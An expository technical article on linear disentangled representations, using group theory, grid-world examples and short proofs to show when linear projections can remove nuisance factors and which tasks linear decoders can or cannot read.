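# Linear disentangled representations: why linear decoders and projections can separate task-relevant from nuisance information

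## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A linear disentangled representation is an internal code, in a neural network or a brain, with a separate part for each independent kind of change in the world. Each change acts on its own part as a matrix. For instance, a change in an object's colour alters only the colour part of the code. Machine-learning researchers took an interest in such codes because they might make later learning easier. The review article *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) gives the reason: linear decoders can read the task-relevant information out of such a code, and "nuisance" information "can be easily ignored using a linear projection".

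A representation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a network or a brain produces for one input, such as the activations of a layer or the firing rates of a few hundred neurons. A factor is one aspect of the world that can change while the others stay the same. Which factors count as nuisances depends on the task. In an example from the review, the task is to count the objects on a table, so the objects' colour, their location and the lighting are all nuisances. If the task were to sort the same objects by colour, colour would be the only task-relevant factor.

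A linear decoder multiplies each coordinate of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. To output a class instead of a number, it then checks whether the sum passes a threshold. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. A linear projection is a matrix that leaves vectors in one subspace unchanged and sends vectors in a complementary subspace to zero. The claim is about the format of information as well as its amount, because a code can hold everything about an object's colour in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

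"Linear" in "linear disentangled representation" describes how changes in the world act on the code, while in "linear decoder" and "linear projection" it describes how a later stage reads the code. The review moves from the first meaning to the second in half a sentence and gives no derivation there, so readers need careful definitions of these terms before they can check the step.

### A world with one object

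*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) gives the definition behind the claim and explains it with a grid world. One object sits on a square grid. It can step up, down, left or right, and it can change colour by stepping around a circle of hues. When it steps off one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. With eight columns, eight rows and eight colours, this world has 512 states. Three numbers from 0 to 7 describe each state: column x, row y and colour c.

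The transformations of this world, such as "two steps right" or "one step up and three steps around the hue circle", form a group. This means that applying any two in succession gives a transformation in the set, one transformation does nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Composition must also be associative, which is always true of successive transformations. Eight steps right count as doing nothing because they return the object to where it began.

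The mathematics depends on the wrap-around. In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023) worked out what happens without it in a two-by-two grid. With wrap-around, every sequence of moves has one of four effects. When they added a single wall and made the agent stay put if it walked into it, the number of distinct effects rose to 26, and the set was no longer a group. A step to the right then leaves the agent in the square beside the wall whether it started there or one square to the left, so no single move can undo that step from both starting points. Dean and colleagues prove that the 2018 definition can fully describe the effects of an agent's moves in exactly those worlds where every move is available in every state and has an inverse that works from every state. This excludes worlds where the agent can eat food, as well as ordinary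 rooms with walls.

The grid world's group contains three smaller groups, or subgroups: the horizontal moves Gx, the vertical moves Gy and the colour changes Gc, with eight members each. Every transformation can be written in exactly one way as a combination of one member from each subgroup, and the result is the same whether the object moves or changes colour first. Under these two conditions, the group is the direct product of its subgroups, written G = Gx × Gy × Gc. In a direct product, order may still matter within a subgroup. The 2022 review gives the example of three tables, each with a cube and a pyramid on it. Changing the order of two reshufflings of the cubes can change the result, but reshuffling the cubes never interferes with reshuffling the pyramids. Some groups, including the rotations of an object in three dimensions, do not split into the subgroups one would expect.

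A group is a set of transformations with a rule for combining them. An action of the group specifies what each transformation does to a particular kind of object, and one group can act on several kinds. For example, "one step right" acts on states of the grid world by adding 1 to x, with 7 wrapping around to 0. It can also act on vectors by changing their coordinates. In any action, the transformation that does nothing must leave every object unchanged, and applying h and then g must have the same effect as applying the combined transformation gh. A linear action assigns each transformation g a matrix ρ(g), so the second requirement becomes ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h).

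What links the two actions is the encoder. A state w of the world gives rise to an image, the network turns the image into a vector, and f(w) stands for the result of both steps. The map f is equivariant if

f(g·w) = g·f(w)

for every transformation g and every state w. Changing the world and then encoding gives the same vector as encoding first and then changing the vector. A map F is invariant if F(g·w) = F(w), so that the change leaves no trace in the output at all.

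Equivariance alone is a weak requirement, so nearly all the content of the definition lies in the conditions it adds to equivariance. Higgins and colleagues note that if the encoder gives different states different vectors, one can define the action on a vector by finding the state it encodes, transforming that state, and encoding the result. This can fail only when two states share a vector, as when one object hides behind another.

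### The definition and a worked case

Let the group of the world's transformations be a direct product, G = G₁ × … × Gₙ. A representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if G acts on the space Z of vectors, if f is equivariant, and if the space splits as

Z = Z₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Zₙ

in such a way that Gᵢ alone affects Zᵢ and every other subgroup leaves Zᵢ as it is. The sign ⊕ means that each vector in Z is, in exactly one way, a sum of one vector from each subspace. The representation is linear disentangled if, in addition, each Gᵢ acts on its Zᵢ by matrices. In suitable coordinates the matrix for a whole transformation then has one block per subgroup down its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Nothing in the definition settles how many dimensions a subspace has, and the subspaces need not line up with single neurons or single coordinates.

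For the grid world, Higgins and colleagues give an encoder that meets the definition:

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N))

Each entry is a complex number on the unit circle, which amounts to two real coordinates, a cosine and a sine. With N = 8, one step of any factor is a turn of 45 degrees. Take the object in column 1, row 2, with colour 4. Its column becomes (cos 45°, sin 45°), or about (0.71, 0.71). Its row becomes (cos 90°, sin 90°) = (0, 1) and its colour (cos 180°, sin 180°) = (−1, 0). To move the object one step right, multiply the first pair by the matrix that rotates a plane by 45 degrees:

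```
[ 0.71  -0.71 ] [ 0.71 ]   [ 0 ]
[ 0.71   0.71 ] [ 0.71 ] = [ 1 ]
```

The result is (cos 90°, sin 90°), which is the code for column 2. The other four coordinates do not change. A colour step changes the last pair in the same way and leaves the first four unchanged.

| State | Column pair | Row pair | Colour pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: x = 1, y = 2, c = 4 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| After one step right | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
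| After one colour step instead | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 | −0.71, −0.71 |

The same matrix moves the object right from every column, including the last, where it turns the code for column 7 into the code for column 0. Applying it eight times returns the object to its starting column. The fixed subspace of Gc is the set of vectors that colour changes leave unchanged, which are those with zeros in the last two places.

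This example illustrates both halves of the 2022 claim. A linear decoder can detect whether the object is in column 1 by giving the first two coordinates a weight of 0.71 each and the others a weight of zero. The weighted sum is 1 in column 1, about 0.71 in the neighbouring columns and lower elsewhere, so a threshold of 0.85 identifies column 1 for every row and colour. Multiplying by a matrix that keeps the first four coordinates and replaces the last two with zeros removes colour, so two states that differ only in colour then have the same vector. One convenient encoder does not establish the claim for all linear disentangled representations.

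Each rotation block in the example is an irreducible action, meaning a linear action that does not break into smaller ones. A 45-degree turn maps no line through the origin onto itself, so the moves preserve no smaller nonzero subspace of the plane. Every linear action of a finite group is a combination of irreducible ones. In these terms, the definition allows at most one subgroup to have any effect within each irreducible block.

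Changing the encoder's first entry from e^(2πix/8) to e^(2πi(x+c)/8), with the other entries unchanged, breaks that rule. A step right and a colour step now both rotate the first pair of coordinates. Every transformation still acts by a matrix and the vector still determines the state, but column and colour share a block, so the code is entangled with respect to Gx × Gy × Gc.

The same code is also a linear disentangled representation with respect to a different decomposition of the same group. This decomposition keeps Gx and Gy but replaces the pure colour changes with changes that pair each colour step with a step left. Such a paired step leaves x + c unchanged and turns only the colour pair, while a step right turns only the first pair. A code is therefore disentangled only relative to a chosen list of factors. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group may decompose into subgroups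 that mix colour and position. They make the substantial assumption that the structure of the world dictates a "natural" decomposition, suggest that an agent could discover it by acting on the world, and leave the problem of finding it to future work.

The list of subgroups can also be coarser or finer. If all changes of position are treated as a single subgroup, the code needs only a position subspace and a colour subspace, and the axes inside the position subspace can be rotated freely. The 2018 paper wrongly suggests that a four-step cycle may split into smaller cycles. A cycle splits only when its length is the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor other than 1, as 6 is of 2 and 3, so the eight-step cycles in the worked case cannot be split.

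### Why the encoder keeps the nuisances

If colour will only be ignored, the encoder could discard it at the start. Much of computer vision took this approach. A network trained to name objects should give the same output for an object in any position, pose or lighting, and Higgins, Racanière and Rezende observe that some of the most successful deep-learning systems do learn invariant codes. They concede that this is not a problem for a system that will only face the few tasks it was trained on.

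One objection to invariant representations is that they discard information a system may need when it reuses them for another task. An invariant map gives the same output for a state and a transformed version of that state, so the difference between the two cannot be recovered from the output. For example, a set of robots might fall into two classes, those with bodies and those without, and also vary in the shape of their heads and arms. A code that maps every robot in a class to the same point makes the classes easy to tell apart but makes it impossible to group the robots by their arms. Whether arm shape is a nuisance depends on the next task, which is unknown when the encoder is trained.

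Equivariant coding postpones the choice of which factors to discard. The full vector keeps every factor, while each subspace is invariant to all the subgroups but its own. A task can then add its own invariant step at the end, because an invariant map F applied after an equivariant map H is itself invariant: F(H(g·x)) = F(g·H(x)) = F(H(x)). In the grid world, the projection that zeroes the colour pair is such a step, and a different task can apply a different projection to the same vector. The argument for equivariant coding is stronger when tasks are more varied and harder to predict. For a single known task, it gives no reason to keep information the task doesn't need. The approach is also worthwhile only if the projection takes little computation, which is why the linear part of the claim matters.

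Neuroscientists had reached a similar view of vision about a decade before the formal definition. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) represent all the images of one face, across poses, sizes and positions, as a curved surface in the space of neural responses, called the object's manifold. At the retina, the manifolds of two faces are like two crumpled sheets of paper pressed together. The sheets do not cross, so identity information is present, but no flat plane separates them. On this view, the visual system untangles the sheets until a plane can pass between them. A single downstream neuron can then report which face is present by summing its weighted inputs and applying a threshold. DiCarlo and Cox also argue that a good code flattens and aligns the sheets rather than collapsing each to a point, so that another linear readout can recover the pose. They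 did not use group theory, and they sought a linear readout of identity rather than a matrix for each change of pose.

### Four properties that share the word "linear"

Discussions of disentangling often conflate four properties, though a representation can have some without the others. One is the linear split, in which the space divides into subspaces that are each affected by only one subgroup. This is the third condition of the general definition, and it doesn't restrict how a subgroup moves vectors within its subspace. Another is linearity of the action, which requires those movements to be matrix multiplications. A disentangled representation that also meets this condition is a linear disentangled representation.

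Linear decodability concerns a factor's value, not its changes. In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) call a code explicit if a simple mapping, such as a linear one, recovers the value of a factor from it. To measure explicitness, they fit a logistic-regression classifier, a linear decoder that outputs a probability, for each value of each factor. They then score how reliably the classifier ranks inputs with that value above inputs without it. They distinguish explicitness from modularity, where each coordinate carries information about at most one factor, and from compactness, where a factor occupies only one or a few coordinates. They reject compactness as a requirement. An orientation θ fits into one number, but the pair (sin θ, cos θ) places 359 degrees next to 0 degrees, as it should, since the two are one degree apart. The grid-world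 code uses such a pair for each of its three circles. Higgins and colleagues discuss the same three criteria and state that their general definition does not require linear decodability. They return to it only when discussing linear disentangled representations.

The remaining property is orthogonality, which means that the subspaces are at right angles to each other. The definition doesn't require this, although it holds in the worked case. Suppose we add the fifth coordinate of the grid-world code to the first. The colour plane tilts towards the column plane, so the two are no longer perpendicular, but the code still splits into subspaces and every transformation still acts by a matrix. A projection that removes colour by mapping onto the other subspaces must now be oblique, because it moves vectors along the tilted colour plane instead of at right angles to those subspaces.

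Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that angles are defined only relative to an inner product, the rule that measures lengths and angles. Among invertible linear changes of coordinates, only rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings preserve angles. Any invertible linear change preserves decodability, provided that the decoder changes too. If a matrix A transforms the vectors, the inverse transpose of A must transform the decoder's weights. A decoder's weights and a direction in the representation are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are lists of the same length, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. The paper applies this distinction to research on language models, where "linear representation" may refer to a constant offset between vectors, a linear readout or a sum of feature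 directions.

Orthogonal axes can still make it easier for a decoder to learn from scarce data. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, simulated a code for two yes-or-no variables and tilted their axes towards each other. The variables remained linearly separable throughout, so a good decoder always existed, but classifiers that learned from a few noisy examples did worse as the tilt grew.

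"Non-linear mapping" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean a non-linear action inside a subspace that is otherwise separate. Higgins and colleagues found an example when they trained CCI-VAE, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, on pictures of a grid world. Column, row and shade each ended up with roughly one coordinate of their own, so the factors were separate. But a step right added a constant to the column coordinate, which a matrix multiplication can't do, because a matrix always sends the zero vector to itself. The network also represented each factor as a line, although each one wraps around, so the first and last columns were at opposite ends.

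The phrase can also mean that the encoder has arranged the factors so that no linear split between them exists. The code that stores x + c and c is an example. Its action is linear, and subtraction modulo 8 recovers x. But performing that subtraction on the coordinates requires multiplying entries of one pair by entries of the other, which no linear map can do. No subspace of that code responds to column alone. When Higgins, Racanière and Rezende contrast linear with non-linear mappings, they mean changes within subspaces that are already separate, so they assume the split exists.

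## Proofs of what a linear decoder can read and a projection can remove

Once the split exists, one can prove in a few lines that a linear projection can discard the nuisance information. The claim that a linear decoder can read the task-relevant information holds for some tasks and provably fails for others.

### Removing a nuisance

Sort the factors into those the task depends on and the nuisances. Write each vector as a pair (t, n), where t lies in the subspace for the task factors and n in the subspace for the nuisances. In the grid world with colour as the nuisance, t holds the column and row pairs and n holds the colour pair. Let Q be the projection that keeps t and replaces n with zero. Take any state w with code f(w) = (t, n) and any nuisance transformation h, such as three steps around the hue circle. Then

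Q f(h·w) = Q(h·f(w)) = Q(t, h·n) = (t, 0) = Q f(w).

The first equality follows from equivariance, and the second follows from the split, since h changes nothing outside the nuisance subspace. The projection's output is therefore the same before and after every nuisance transformation.

The argument does not require h to act linearly. Colour changes could move vectors within the nuisance subspace in any way, and Q would still discard the result. Nuisances are therefore easy to remove from any disentangled representation whose parts are subspaces, although in the 2022 review Higgins and colleagues present this as a benefit of linear mappings. In the 2018 paper, Higgins and colleagues want linear actions for a different reason. They expect that an agent could learn to predict the effects of its own moves more efficiently if those effects were linear.

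The proof shows that the projection removes the nuisance information, but not that it keeps anything useful. For example, an encoder that maps every state to the zero vector meets the definition, and projecting its output preserves nothing. To guarantee that useful information remains, we also need to assume that the encoder maps different states to different vectors. A change of column alters only t, so the vectors before and after the change must then differ in t, and Q keeps that difference.

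### When the subspaces are not at right angles

A projection is determined by its range, whose vectors it leaves unchanged, and its null space, whose vectors it sends to zero. To remove a nuisance, the null space must be the nuisance subspace, but the range can still vary. If the range is the task subspace, the projection is oblique unless the two subspaces are orthogonal. If the range is the orthogonal complement of the nuisance subspace, the projection is orthogonal. Both projections remove the nuisance completely, because the change that a nuisance transformation makes to a vector lies in the null space. They differ in how they affect task information and noise.

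The smallest example has one task direction and one nuisance direction. Let a be the task value and b the nuisance value, and let the code be a·u + b·v, where u and v are vectors of length 1. Choose coordinates in which v = (1, 0). If u and v are 60° apart, then u = (0.5, 0.87) and the code is (0.5a + b, 0.87a). Orthogonal projection drops the first coordinate and leaves 0.87a. Variance scales with the square, so 75% of the task variance remains. The oblique projection divides the second coordinate by 0.87, which recovers a exactly, and places a along u. If the second coordinate contains noise, this division multiplies the noise variance by 1/0.75, or 1.33. The projection removes noise along v, so 1.33 is the largest factor for noise in any direction.

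| Angle between the directions | Task variance left by orthogonal removal | Task variance left by oblique removal | Largest multiple of noise variance under oblique removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 60° | 75% | 100% | 1.33 |
| 10° | 3% | 100% | about 33 |

No linear map that removes a direction v and leaves another direction u unchanged has a smaller maximum stretch than the oblique projection. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* for unit vectors u and v whose cosine is ρ. Write u as ρv + √(1−ρ²)·s, where s has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. A matrix that sends v to zero and leaves u unchanged must send s to u/√(1−ρ²). It therefore stretches s by a factor of 1/√(1−ρ²), and the oblique projection stretches no vector by more than that.

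They also prove a version for maps that only approximately succeed. If the task and nuisance vectors are 10° apart, a map that removes the nuisance entirely and at most doubles the length of any vector must shift the task vector by at least 65% of its length. When the task and nuisance subspaces have more than one dimension, the projection's greatest stretch is 1 divided by the sine of the smallest angle between the subspaces, a standard formula that appears in *On condition numbers of symmetric and nonsymmetric domain decomposition methods* (2019). Engineers who reconstruct signals from samples face the same problem, and *Beyond Bandlimited Sampling* (2008) cautions that oblique projections can greatly increase noise that lies outside the range.

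If two directions lie on one line, no linear map can remove one and keep the other. Samanta and colleagues built 30 small autoencoders in which features A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions. Projecting out B's direction reduced detection of B to chance, but it also raised the mean squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. A linear split rules this case out, because no two of its subspaces share a nonzero vector, but it still allows small angles between subspaces, such as 10° or 1°.

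If two projections have the same null space but different ranges, linear decoders refitted after each make identical predictions, provided that training does not penalise large weights and the loss has a single best solution. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves this. An invertible linear map turns one set of projected vectors into the other, so a refitted decoder can make up the difference by adjusting its weights. In the 60° example, orthogonal removal leaves a task variance of 0.75 for each unit of noise, and oblique removal leaves 1 for each 1.33 units, which is the same ratio, so the decoder only needs to rescale its weights. The range does matter if the decoder keeps its old weights or if training penalises large weights. At 10°, orthogonal removal shrinks the task signal to 17% of its original size, and a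 decoder trained with such a penalty may not amplify it enough.

### Reading a label under every nuisance transformation

Linear actions become important when the decoder has to handle nuisances without a projection beforehand. *Capacity of Group-Invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues, 2021) considers objects that each have a vector r and a label y of +1 or −1. Each element g of a nuisance group acts on the vectors through a matrix ρ(g). A decoder with weights w succeeds if the score w·ρ(g)r has the same sign as y for every object and every g. For instance, it must classify a picture of a cat as a cat wherever the cat is in the frame.

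Let A be the average of all the matrices ρ(g). This average exists for finite groups and for compact groups such as rotations, but not for unlimited enlargement. Ar is then the centre of the vectors that an object passes through as the nuisance varies. Farrell and colleagues prove that a linear decoder can separate the objects under all transformations if and only if one can separate their centres.

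One direction of the proof is immediate. If w succeeds everywhere, all the scores of an object with label +1 are positive, so their average, which is the score of the object's centre, is also positive. The same argument holds for label −1 with the signs reversed.

For the other direction, suppose w separates the centres, and use the new weights Aᵀw, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. The score of a transformed vector is then

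(Aᵀw)·ρ(g)r = w·Aρ(g)r = w·Ar.

The last step holds because Aρ(g) = A. Combining every member of the group with g only reorders the members, so their average stays the same. Every transformed version of the object therefore gets the same score as the object's centre, and that score has the right sign.

The matrix A is a projection whose range is the fixed subspace of the nuisance group. In the grid world, the eight colour matrices rotate the colour pair by 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, and these rotations average to zero. All eight leave the other four coordinates unchanged, so their average is the projection Q. This is a practical advantage of linear actions, because anyone with the matrices for the nuisance changes can compute the projection by averaging them, without first knowing where the subspaces lie.

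The lemma turns a question about many transformed vectors into one about a single point for each object, and Thomas Cover had counted the separable labelings of points in 1965. Let N₀ be the dimension of the fixed subspace and P the number of objects. Of the 2^P possible ways to label the objects, the fraction that a linear decoder can separate is

f(P, N₀) = 2^(1−P) · [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N₀−1)],

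where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The formula requires the centres to be in general position, meaning that no N₀ of them, or fewer, satisfy a linear relation. If the decoder also adds a constant, N₀ + 1 replaces N₀, because a constant works like one more coordinate that always equals 1 and that no transformation changes.

If N₀ = 3 and the decoder includes a constant, the sum has four terms. For four objects, it is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8, and dividing by 2³ gives 1, so the decoder can separate every labeling. For eight objects, the sum is 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64, so the decoder can separate 64 out of 128 labelings, or half. For twelve, it is 1 + 11 + 55 + 165 = 232 out of 2,048, or about 11%.

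The total number of coordinates doesn't appear in the formula. In the convolutional layers of image-recognition networks, each filter slides over the picture and produces one activation per location. When the picture shifts, the activations shift with it, and only each filter's average activation stays fixed. A layer with 100 filters and 100 locations therefore has 10,000 activations but only 100 fixed dimensions. Farrell and colleagues checked the formula on a layer with random weights and on VGG-11, a network trained to classify small photographs. They trained linear classifiers on 100 random labelings at a time, and the fraction of labelings that the classifiers separated matched the prediction. For this test they made the filters wrap around at the picture's edges, so that the shifts form a group. With ordinary edges, the fraction was somewhat higher but depended on the number of filters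 in the same way.

In a disentangled representation, nuisance transformations leave every vector in the task subspace unchanged, so N₀ is at least the dimension of that subspace. Without the split into task and nuisance subspaces, this bound is not guaranteed, even if every transformation acts linearly.

### A linear action without a split

Suppose each state is a point in the plane at distance r from the origin and angle θ, and its code is (r cos θ, r sin θ). The task is to identify the object by its distance, and the angle is the nuisance. Changing the angle multiplies the code by a rotation matrix, and changing the distance multiplies it by a number, so both actions are linear. But both act on the whole plane. No line through the origin maps to itself under every rotation, so the plane has no subspace for distance alone.

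As the angle varies, two objects at distances 1 and 2 trace out two circles centred at the origin. By the lemma, no linear decoder separates these circles. The fixed subspace contains only the zero vector, so N₀ = 0. Adding a constant raises the count to 1, which is only enough to give every object the same label.

A linear decoder with a threshold can still do better than chance here. A line that just touches the inner circle has the whole inner circle on one side and a third of the outer circle on the other, so it classifies two-thirds of the points correctly if the two objects are equally common. But when scored by squared error or by the probabilities it assigns, a linear decoder does no better than a constant guess. Holstege and colleagues explain that, for such losses, a linear predictor fails to improve on a constant guess exactly when the label has zero covariance with every coordinate.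 That condition holds here because both coordinates average to zero on each circle.

The squared length of the vector is 1 everywhere on the inner circle and 4 everywhere on the outer one, so it identifies the object at every angle. Computing it requires squaring each coordinate, which a weighted sum of the coordinates cannot do.

A linear disentangled code for the same world is (r, cos θ, sin θ). Doubling the distance doubles the first coordinate, and rotation turns the other two. A decoder can read r by putting a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the others. The two codes hold the same information except at the origin, which has no angle.

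The mixed grid-world code that stores x + c in place of x fails in the same way as the circles. Colour changes rotate the x + c pair and the c pair, so averaging over colours sets both pairs to zero and leaves only the row. No linear decoder can therefore tell two columns apart for all colours, although the full vector determines the column.

### Reading one factor

Once the split has separated out the other factors, what a decoder can do depends on how the encoder arranges a single factor's values inside its subspace. Suppose that the group is finite, that for any two values of the factor some transformation takes one to the other, and that the encoder gives different values different vectors. Then the linear action guarantees that a linear decoder can pick out any single value, such as column 3, from all the others.

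The proof starts with matrices that are rotations or reflections. These preserve length, so the vectors for all the values have the same length and lie on a common sphere, or on a circle in the grid world. The decoder's weights are p, the vector for the wanted value. The score of p is then its squared length. Any other vector of that length scores the squared length multiplied by the cosine of its angle to p, which is less than 1, so a threshold just below the top score isolates p. The weights of 0.71 and 0.71 that detected column 1 in the worked case are an example. The proof extends to any matrices representing a finite group, because a suitable linear change of coordinates always turns them into rotations and reflections without changing what linear decoders can read.

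The guarantee covers single values but not arbitrary groups of values. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide eight columns into two classes. When the columns lie on a circle, a linear decoder amounts to a straight line across the circle's plane. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so each class must be an unbroken arc. An arc can start at eight places and have seven possible lengths, which gives 56 divisions, and two more put all the columns into one class. The decoder can read only these 58 divisions, which matches the count from Cover's formula, 256 · f(8, 3) = 58.

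"Is the object in columns 0 to 3?" is among the 58, but "Is the column number odd?" is not. The even columns and the odd columns each sit at the corners of a square centred on the origin, so any weighted sum has the same average over both groups. No threshold on that sum can therefore put all the even columns on one side and all the odd columns on the other.

A richer encoder can remove this limit without giving up disentanglement. Farrell and colleagues list the irreducible actions of a cycle of steps, which are rotations at different frequencies. For eight columns, frequency 1 turns a pair of coordinates by 45° at each step, frequency 2 by 90° and frequency 3 by 135°. Frequency 4 needs only one coordinate, equal to 1 for even columns and −1 for odd ones, because a 180° turn just reverses signs. An encoder can put any of these blocks into the column subspace, because each depends only on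 the column. Cover's formula gives the number of divisions that a decoder with a constant term can read.

| Frequencies in the column subspace | Coordinates | Readable divisions, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 58 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 198 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 254 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 7 | 256 |

The two divisions missing from the third row both separate odd columns from even ones, with opposite labels. The definition of a linear disentangled representation doesn't specify which frequencies the encoder must include, so it doesn't determine whether a linear decoder can read a column's parity.

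### Reading several factors at once

For tasks that depend on more than one factor, the split itself limits the decoder. A decoder has one set of weights for each subspace, and the vector in each subspace depends on one factor only. In the grid world its score must therefore have the form

score(x, y, c) = s₁(x) + s₂(y) + s₃(c) + constant,

where s₁ can depend on the column in a complicated way but not on the row or the colour. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, call such a function component-wise additive. They point out that a decoder of this form fails on some tasks even for the examples it trained on. Adding more frequencies to each subspace makes no difference, because it only widens the choice of s₁, s₂ and s₃.

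Exclusive-or is the standard example. The answer is yes if exactly one of two yes-or-no factors is on. Suppose a decoder could compute it, with a score above the threshold τ for yes and below τ for no. Then

score(0, 1) + score(1, 0) > 2τ and score(0, 0) + score(1, 1) < 2τ.

But both sums equal s₁(0) + s₁(1) + s₂(0) + s₂(1) plus twice the constant. The same number would have to be both above and below 2τ, so no such decoder exists.

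For the same reason, a linear decoder cannot tell whether the column number equals the row number. For any two different numbers a and b, the states (a, a) and (b, b) require a yes and the states (a, b) and (b, a) require a no, but the scores of the first two states have the same sum as the scores of the other two.

In Lippl and Stachenfeld's other example, one factor determines which of the others matters. For instance, the answer might depend on the column if the object is red and on the row if it is blue. At a position where the column gives yes and the row gives no, red must score higher than blue. At a position where the column gives no and the row gives yes, blue must score higher than red. An additive score cannot meet both requirements, because its difference between red and blue is the same at every position.

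An additive decoder can read whether the column number x is greater than the row number y if s₁(x) = x and s₂(y) = −y, which the full set of frequencies makes possible. Additive decoders can therefore read which of two factors is larger, but not whether they are equal.

If a disentangled code represents each yes-or-no factor as a coordinate of +1 or −1, switching a factor multiplies its coordinate by −1. Two such factors have four states, which can be labeled with two classes in 16 ways. A linear decoder can read 14 of these labelings, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. Three factors have eight states and 256 labelings. A linear decoder can read the two constant labelings and 102 others, according to the count in *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018), for a total of 104, or about 41%. Cover's formula would give 128 for eight points in general position with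 three coordinates and a constant. The disentangled code allows fewer because its states are the corners of a cube, which are not in general position. The four corners of any face satisfy a linear relation, since the two pairs of opposite corners have the same vector sum.

These codes lack products of factors. If two factors a and b are coded as ±1, their product ab is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so adding ab as a third coordinate lets a linear decoder read exclusive-or and all 16 labelings of the four combinations. The product also has a linear action, since switching either factor multiplies it by −1. But the subgroups that switch a and b both act on this coordinate, and the 2018 definition by Higgins and colleagues excludes irreducible actions that combine subgroups. Under that definition, a linear decoder therefore cannot read exclusive-or from a disentangled code.

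The grid world has a similar coordinate for equality. The cosine of 45° times (x − y) is 1 if the column number x equals the row number y and at most 0.71 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.85 on this coordinate tests whether they are equal. The cosine and the matching sine form a pair that rotates in one direction with a step right and in the other with a step up, so a code that includes this pair is no longer disentangled with respect to columns and rows.

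The grid world has 512 states, so a linear decoder would need 512 linearly independent functions of the state to produce any score for any state. Under this definition, a disentangled code can supply at most 22 of them: one constant and seven for each of the three factors. The other 490 involve two or three factors at once.

A later non-linear stage can compute products itself, but this does not ensure correct answers on new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse a decoder that passes a factor-by-factor code through a very wide network with fixed random weights, followed by a trained linear readout. For two factors, its score is s₁(x) + s₂(y) plus a term for the particular pair. The pair term lets the model fit any training set, but it is absent for pairs that never occurred in training, so their scores are additive. A model that has learned that A matches B and that B matches C therefore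 cannot infer that A matches C. In the task with red and blue objects, the model can give the right answer for a new combination of colour, column and row if the colour and column have already occurred together, because the terms for such familiar pairs are enough.

The part of the 2022 claim about linear decoders therefore needs to be restricted to certain tasks. In the review, Higgins and colleagues give single attributes, colour and position, as examples. The sphere argument proves that a linear decoder can identify one value of one attribute if the group is finite and the encoder keeps the values distinct. A linear decoder can also solve tasks that add up evidence from several factors when the subspaces contain the right frequencies. It cannot solve a task that depends on whether two factors match from any disentangled representation, linear or not.

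### Linear reading without a linear action

Linear reading doesn't require a linear action either. In CCI-VAE, the network that Higgins and colleagues trained on a grid world, a step right adds a constant λ to the column coordinate instead of multiplying by a matrix, so the coordinate for column x is roughly λx. A decoder can recover the column number by dividing by λ. The projection argument also doesn't depend on a linear action, so setting the shade coordinate to zero still removes shade.

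A linear decoder can answer different questions here than it can with the circle code. On a line, it uses a threshold to separate low columns from high ones. There are seven places to put the threshold and two ways to label the sides, plus two divisions that give every column the same label, so the decoder can read 16 of the 256 divisions. It cannot answer "Is the object in column 3?" because there are columns on both sides of column 3. The guarantee about single values fails here because it relied on matrices that form a finite group.

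The line code does have one advantage over the two-coordinate circle code: a weighted sum gives the column number. On the circle, opposite columns have opposite vectors, so their scores under any weighted sum plus a constant add up to twice the constant. The numbers of opposite columns don't have a constant sum, since 0 and 4 add up to 4 but 1 and 5 add up to 6.

On a grid without edges or wrap-around, the difference between adding a number and multiplying by a matrix is small. Attach a coordinate that always equals 1, and a step right becomes the matrix

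```
[ 1   λ ] [ λx ]   [ λ(x+1) ]
[ 0   1 ] [ 1  ] = [ 1      ]
```

so the line code with this extra coordinate has a linear action after all. The repair doesn't work on a grid that wraps around. Eight steps right must bring the object back to its starting column, and eight multiplications by this matrix add 8λ to the column coordinate instead.

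## Proofs of what non-linear mappings lose and when linear separation is impossible

If each factor has its own subspace but moves non-linearly inside it, a linear projection can still remove a nuisance, because the proof for the projection Q does not assume that nuisance changes act on the code as matrices. More is lost when the factors have no subspaces of their own, because both the projection and the linear decoder can then fail, even if every change in the world acts on the code as a matrix.

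### Non-linear changes inside separate subspaces

A non-linear mapping can lose the ability to predict a transformation from a few examples. The effects of a matrix on d linearly independent vectors determine its effects on the whole d-dimensional space they span. In the circle code for columns, an agent that has seen one step right from column 0 and one from column 1 can solve for the rotation matrix, which then predicts the step from the other six columns. If the encoder instead places the eight columns at arbitrary points in the plane, a step right still takes each point to the next, but the first two steps no longer determine the other six. The agent must learn each step separately or find some other regularity.

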